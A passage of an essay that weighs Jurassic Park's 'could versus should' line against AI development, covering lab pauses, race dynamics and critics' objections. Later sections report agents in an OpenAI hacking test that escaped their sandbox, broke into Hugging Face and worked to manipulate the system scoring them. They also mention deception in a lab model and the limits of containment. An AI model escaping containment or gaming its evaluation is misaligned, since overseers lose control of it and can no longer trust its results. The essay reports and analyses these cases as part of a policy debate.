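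For a lab acting alone, this looks like a poor trade. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also argues that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. At 5 to 7%, one lab would have to pause for 14 to 21 years to gain the world a single year. In practice it could never gain that year, because it would drop out of the race long before then, and waiting longer would add nothing.

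These numbers largely support the race argument, though not completely, since the effect is 2 days rather than zero. They also leave out the delay's main purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal and its next model better behaved, the delay has value even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date.

Rivals only partly explain why such a small share of the pause became real delay. Anthropic delayed a training run but did not stop its research, so its own staff kept making progress too. If every lab copied the delay, no competitor could use the time to get ahead, and that share would probably rise. It would still fall well short of 100% unless the labs also slowed their research.

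The design of a pause therefore matters as well as the number of labs that join it. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Dewi Gould and J Bostock used the AI Futures Project's latest model to test Amodei's other idea, the wait before a new system can help with research. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. These delays are longer than the waits, presumably because the waits recur with each new model. Lifland gets smaller numbers for earlier milestones, with a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Even 126 days is only about a third of a year, well short of what Amodei hopes for.

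Lifland concludes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the US is serious, then negotiate, and resume slowly only if the talks failed. Amodei still thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, and he believes it is possible to build it safely.

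If one lab's restraint achieves little because the others carry on, the labs have a reason to seek an agreement that binds them all. The scientists in the novel treat the same fact as permission to go ahead. The employees who signed the July statement drew the better conclusion, but most presumably returned to work on more capable models while they waited for governments to act.

### Whether the worry is sincere

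Some critics doubt that the labs mean what they say. In *Counterfeit righteousness*, Binoy Kampmark (2026) asks why the people developing superintelligence built something they now say could escape control. Kampmark suspects a coordinated campaign, because Amodei's September essay appeared only days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives." An older version of the charge is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Goudarzi reports that the linguist Emily Bender responded to the 2023 statement by listing data theft, wasted energy and amplified bias.

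The timing of two documents is weak evidence of a plot, and Alexander has good evidence against one. Amodei gave the same warning years before he had anything to sell. Many people with no stake in the labs are also worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and still works there, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone.

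But sincerity does not excuse the labs, and it may make their conduct worse. Most people judge someone who knowingly imposes a danger on others more harshly than someone who never noticed it. Malcolm accuses Hammond's scientists of carelessness, whereas Thompson accuses the labs' leaders of recklessness, because they beg the world to make them brake while "pressing down on the accelerator with every fiber of their being." In the labs' defence, people who have recognized a danger can prepare for it, and OpenAI could hardly have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra if nobody had been looking for deception.

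Bengio makes the same complaint about conduct. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September, he said that the companies admit to catastrophic risks and offer no convincing technical solution, but say they are locked in a race. Altman and Amodei gave very similar speeches, and Altman said, "We have a choice in front of us." Bengio answered in his October appeal that the chief executives do not act as if they believe they have one. He asked employees who put safety first to leave.

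Bengio also rejects the race argument, saying that no company and neither country is ready to build AI safely. If he is right, this is a strong reply, because winning the race offers no protection if the winner cannot control what it has built. Dearnaley assumes, in giving the 80% and 60% figures, that the careful lab usually can control it. Bengio has a stake in the matter, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit developing a different kind of AI, and his appeal is also a recruitment notice.

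Coxon describes a milder failing than hypocrisy. In an interview that Bengio quotes, he says many of his former colleagues feel "almost resignation." They accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they think there is a decent chance the whole thing gets out of control. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) likewise blames competition, which pushes every company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

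The labs reply that their conduct has changed as the danger has grown. Amodei says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not.

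Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the change is far too small. He compares the labs to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the car to stop. He first read the September essay as an offer from Amodei to slow to 50, then revised that to 85 after seeing the 14-day wait.

Outsiders also have trouble checking what the labs report about themselves. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and relabelled a normal gap as a pause. Another replied that someone inside would expose such a trick. Evaluators with employee-level access could settle such doubts, which is a good reason to want them in every lab. They would find it harder to test Amodei's broader promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely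 was impossible, because he has not said what evidence would convince him.

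## Whether the story is a good guide to AI

The labs did ask whether they should build AI, but *Jurassic Park* might still be a useful warning about what happens when they go ahead. Most objections to using it this way are older than ChatGPT. People first raised them about cloning, science fiction or the film itself.

### A novelist chose the ending

The dinosaurs escape because Michael Crichton wrote the story that way, so their escape is no reason to expect AI to escape. Treating an invented story as evidence about reality is a mistake that Eliezer Yudkowsky described in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). When he talked about very smart AI, people would bring up the nuclear war it caused in *The Terminator*. They treated the film as a historical case, as if the war had happened on another planet much like Earth, though they did not think the film was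 a prophecy.

Yudkowsky argues that stories make poor forecasts because they have to entertain. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that films hardly ever show humanity suddenly going extinct without being replaced, however likely that might be. A forecaster can also spread probability over many outcomes, while a novelist has to pick one and fill in the details. Yudkowsky measures the evidence needed to single out a scenario in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Picking one scenario out of 2^100 equally likely ones takes 100 bits, and the first 98 leave only four candidates. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to find a scenario worth discussing, and people who start from a film haven't gathered it.

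Crichton wasn't forecasting from the state of the genetic engineering industry. Asked whether he had visited genetic engineering firms for the book, he answered, "Why would I? They don't know how to make a dinosaur," according to Deborah Scott's University of Edinburgh post. Miles Klee, who calls himself "a professional shitposter," quotes the could/should line in MEL Magazine to reject it. He says that without a disaster there would have been no story and no bestseller. He thinks a dinosaur zoo where everyone has a great time is "roughly a billion times more plausible," though this is not a careful estimate.

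This objection mostly doesn't apply to the line itself, because a story can raise a question without proving an answer. Malcolm speaks at lunch, before the dinosaurs escape. His point that being able to do something doesn't justify doing it would be just as sound if the park had succeeded. Only people who cite the deaths on the island as a reason to expect deaths from AI are relying on fictional evidence.

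But Yudkowsky also worries about which questions a story leads people to ask. *The Terminator* makes them wonder who would win a war against robots, and *Jurassic Park* makes them think about escapes. Those questions don't help much with harm from technology that does exactly what its owners want. Ari Schulman makes this complaint about biotechnology in *Jurassic Generation* (2013). He worries more about parents selecting children to suit their preferences than about monsters, and he regrets that no comparable film shows people destroying themselves "quietly, without the spectacle."

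### A badly run park

A competent manager could have prevented most of what goes wrong in the film. *An Analysis of Ethical Issues in the Film "Jurassic Park"* (G. Stolyarov II, 2007) argues that Hammond should have gone more slowly and started with plant-eaters, which the existing fences would probably have held. He should also have screened staff well enough to keep out Dennis Nedry, the programmer who sabotages the park, and used DNA from a frog that cannot change sex. Stolyarov writes that every field has deceivers, but that this "does not justify curtailing endeavors in those fields."

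Klee adds that the game warden wanted the velociraptors destroyed, and that Hammond spent billions on the park but had only two men in the control room on the night of the disaster. IT Brew points out that the fences "fail open", meaning they switch off when the system shuts down. Phil Plait, in Syfy's *The Science of Jurassic Park*, says chaos theory has nothing to do with the plot, which is just "a story having an inept antagonist." If these critics are right, the lesson is that people can go ahead once they have built better fences.

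Malcolm replies that attempts to control complex systems fail. His best evidence is that the dinosaurs are breeding, because frog DNA has let some of the females turn male. This would have happened without Nedry or the storm. Stolyarov's remedy, using a different frog, is easy to suggest in hindsight, but the park's geneticist would have had to foresee the problem. *Emergent Emergencies in Complex Ecosystems* similarly blames the novel's disaster on the characters' failure to understand emergence, in which the parts of a system together produce behaviour that none of them shows alone.

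Schulman gives an example from the novel that involves no villain. A researcher sends a half-eaten animal to a laboratory, along with a guess that it is a kind of lizard. Nobody at the laboratory can identify the species, so the laboratory repeats the guess, and the researcher takes this as confirmation. Nobody there realizes for some time that the animal is not a lizard.

As a general rule, though, Malcolm's reply is too broad. Airlines and power grids are complex, and people run them safely most of the time. Schulman, who admires the film, thinks warnings like Malcolm's have encouraged needless fear of nuclear energy. Engineers in these industries have learned from failures that were small enough to survive. Building better fences is a reasonable plan for AI if its early failures are also small and instructive, but a bad one if the first serious failure leaves no chance to recover.

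### The cost of not building

Malcolm considers the harm the park might do but not what people would lose without it. Klee says he would like to feed a brachiosaurus on holiday, and that a few accidents have not stopped anyone riding roller coasters. Matthew Yglesias (2022), in *We should build Jurassic Park*, calls the film one of his favourites but says it promotes "an unfortunate anti-progress worldview."

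*How Jurassic Park Author Michael Crichton Felt About Critics* (Ryan Scott, 2026) quotes a *Playboy* interview in which Crichton said people had accused him of feeding public fears and holding science back. He called this "baloney" and asked why, if it were true, so many American natural history museums were putting on *Jurassic Park* shows. Schulman, who saw the film as a small child, thinks it probably did more than anything else to make his generation enthusiastic about science.

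This is decent evidence that the story did not put people off science, but it does not show that Malcolm's argument is pro-science. He calls discovery a violent act, and a museum visitor can love dinosaurs without wanting anyone to clone them.

A 2026 essay on the website HumanProgress makes a more serious case for building AI, without mentioning the film. It compares AI's critics to the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, whose characters discover things they would have been better off not knowing. The essay then describes a disagreement between Bostrom and the physicist David Deutsch. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, but one may be black and destroy the civilization that draws it. Deutsch replies that every white ball reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge helps people protect themselves.

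A civilization's chance of survival depends heavily on whether the risk falls with each draw. To use invented numbers, if every draw carried a 1% chance of disaster, a civilization would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 draws. If the risk started at 1% and halved after each draw, it would have about a 98% chance of surviving any number of draws. The essay also points out that the asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out about 76% of species, none of which had the technology to deflect it. On this view, the dinosaurs died of a problem that knowledge could have solved, whereas Malcolm says that nature selected them for extinction.

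Yglesias doesn't accept that the benefits of progress in general show that AI will be good. In Slow Boring's *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy*, he agrees that technology has made people far better off but denies that every technology is therefore good, citing crack cocaine and cigarettes. He calls the attempt to build superintelligence "self-evidently risky." In *Technological progress isn't always good* (2026), he says optimists are right in the vast majority of cases, but that ships able to cross the Atlantic brought the Inca only harm. So he dislikes the film's general attitude to progress but shares its worry when the technology is AI.

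Deutsch's argument also supports building AI eventually more than it supports building it fast. If some inventions make later ones safer, it makes sense to work on the protective ones first. Asteroids that size are so rare that waiting a few years for superintelligence would barely increase the danger from them. The deaths of patients during a delay are a more serious concern.

### Who decides, and by what test

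Malcolm never explains how to tell whether someone should do something, so writers who want an answer have had to bring in a test from elsewhere. *"That Was Hammond's Mistake" Jurassic Park's Exploration of a Moral Question* (2025) draws on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who derived moral laws from the nature of things. The Federalist (2018) connects the line to G. K. Chesterton's parable of the fence, in which nobody may remove a fence before finding out why it is there. Stolyarov uses four principles familiar from medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. Contrary to Malcolm, he concludes that the park would be acceptable with stricter precautions.

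Chesterton's rule suits institutions because somebody set them up for a reason. The extinction of the dinosaurs and humans' position as the most intelligent species on Earth have no original purpose to look up, though the rule may still encourage caution about changing them.

The line also leaves open who should decide. In the film, Hammond decides under pressure from his investors, and the tourists who would bear the risk have no say. In a 1993 interview that Schulman quotes, Crichton said that "science is too important to leave to scientists". Deborah Scott describes how the decision can end up with scientists anyway. If a practice needs new rules only when it is really new, people tend to assume that only scientists can judge whether it is.

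Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI wants governments to decide, and argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that they should ban superintelligence now, before another warning shot. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, have proposed the narrower step of letting the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down models it considers too dangerous.

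The main argument against this, made by a reader of Yglesias's essay on techno-optimism, is that activists and officials generally don't know enough to judge which technologies should go ahead. That is a fair worry about the details of regulation. But someone can know how a model works without knowing how much danger other people should have to accept, and the labs' experts have a financial interest in the answer.

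### How AI differs from dinosaurs

Malcolm has an easier case to make than AI's critics do, because he asks people to give up much less. Hammond's dinosaurs are an attraction, so if the park stayed closed, investors would lose their money and the public would miss a day out. AI agents are already ordinary working tools. Cal Newport (2026) says in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that millions of software developers use them every day with minimal problems.

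AI is also far easier to copy than a dinosaur. InGen has to grow every animal from an egg, and when Nedry dies, his container of stolen embryos disappears in the mud. A model is a set of files, which a thief can copy while the owner keeps the original. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and they cannot recall those copies, whereas the park's game warden could try to shoot an escaped velociraptor.

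InGen is the only company with living dinosaurs, so closing its park would remove the danger until a rival caught up. Several companies in the United States and China are building advanced AI, and the others would continue if one closed. The race argument is therefore stronger for AI than it would have been for Hammond.

Commentators use the comparison mostly to talk about containment, as Jeffrey Ladish does with his velociraptors. But a fence that holds a tyrannosaur this year will probably hold it next year, whereas AI models keep getting better at finding ways out. A reader comment on Slow Boring quotes the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who thought that confining a much faster mind was impractical. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its captors and so could do a year's planning in about 32 seconds of their time.

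### The Hugging Face break-in

The incident of July 2026 tests the comparison. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had deliberately removed some of their usual restrictions. The agents were supposed to stay inside a secure test environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find information that would help them with the test. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* notes that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented."

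In *From simulation to reality*, José Mauricio Duque (2026) was reminded of another of Malcolm's lines, "Life finds a way", a looser reference to the film than the could/should line. Duque writes that human hackers would have needed weeks for what the models did in hours. That makes the models perhaps a hundred times faster, far less than Vinge's factor of a million but still fast enough to get past the safeguards.

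Much of the evidence fits the picture of a badly run park. Duque quotes Andrew Chipman of the security firm ProCircular, who said OpenAI appeared to have taken no basic measures to isolate the models and should have physically separated the test from the internet. Newport calls the experiment negligent and says OpenAI released its agents into "poorly fenced digital wilds." OpenAI's staff had seen agents breaking out of test environments as early as May, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

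OpenAI responded largely by improving its equivalent of the park's fences. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes the company as saying it was strengthening containment, monitoring and access controls. A month later, Tolga Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for judging whether its models were too dangerous. If the report is right, the move looks uncomfortably like Hammond's cost-cutting in the control room.

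Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that tests AI models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in with two other researchers. She told Axios that relying only on more secure test environments is a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months and will look hard for holes if they still have the same motives. Her argument is the same as Malcolm's, but she has better evidence because she can say what will defeat the test environments' security and roughly when.

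Chipman is probably right that physical separation would have prevented this break-in, but it is not a general solution, because developers want agents that can work with real software on real networks. Hammond's dinosaurs could earn him money without leaving their pens. An AI agent shut away from everything would be safer but much less useful.

The comparison is weaker on motive. A tyrannosaur hunts by instinct, while OpenAI's agents were trying to do well on a test that OpenAI had set. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and even after finding the answers they kept working together to understand and manipulate the system that would score them. Malcolm's "Life finds a way" suggests a creature struggling to be free, which doesn't describe these agents well. Cotra wants researchers to learn how to make models that have no urge to cheat, and wants common rules enforced on every lab. The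 closest parallel in the novel is Henry Wu's plan for slower, tamer dinosaurs, which Hammond rejected because he wanted real ones.

The investigation also had no equivalent in *Jurassic Park*, where nobody has to rely on the dinosaurs to find out what went wrong. There was so much material that the researchers relied on AI agents to analyse it, including one that had taken part in the break-in. They do not believe it deceived them, but they cannot confirm this.

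### Whether the labs can build superintelligence

Newport expects more incidents like this one, but not a catastrophe, because he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build superintelligence. He believes nobody knows how, many key innovations are still missing, and making today's language models larger will not supply them. He dismisses the idea of AI improving itself as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s. If he is right, the scientists Malcolm criticizes are a poor comparison, because they could clone dinosaurs. There would still be the question of whether the labs should try to build superintelligence, and Newport believes that trying makes them reckless.

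Newport was responding to Anthropic employees who had just said that such AI could kill billions of people within a few years. Evan Hubinger, whom Thompson quotes, says he fears superintelligence that arises from self-improving AI. He also says AI is improving itself faster than Anthropic expected. Jacob Coxon thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are "racing straight to self-improving super intelligence."

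These are opinions rather than proof, although both men know the labs' work from the inside. Newport's case also has gaps, since he does not name the missing innovations, and the age of an idea is not evidence that it will fail.

The July break-in is also some evidence against Newport. If Duque is right that the models did in hours what would take human hackers weeks, they already outperform people at one difficult kind of intellectual work. That is far from outperforming people at nearly all intellectual work, but Newport's claim that nobody has any idea how to get there looks too confident.

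In the novel, Malcolm is himself skeptical of talk of catastrophe. Jonathan Miltimore quotes the passage in FEE's *What Dr. Ian Malcolm Understood about Our Planet* (2019). Hammond is relieved that the dinosaurs did not get loose and destroy the planet, and Malcolm calls him an "egomaniacal idiot" for thinking they could. Malcolm says that even if radiation killed every plant and animal, life would survive somewhere and spread again, though it might take a few billion years to recover its variety.

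Miltimore concludes that the true danger is people's belief that they can destroy the planet. But Malcolm agrees with Hammond that humans might well be gone, and adds, "The planet is not in jeopardy. We are in jeopardy." People who warn about superintelligence are mostly worried about humans too. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their warning is about human extinction, which could happen even if bacteria survived under the Arctic ice.
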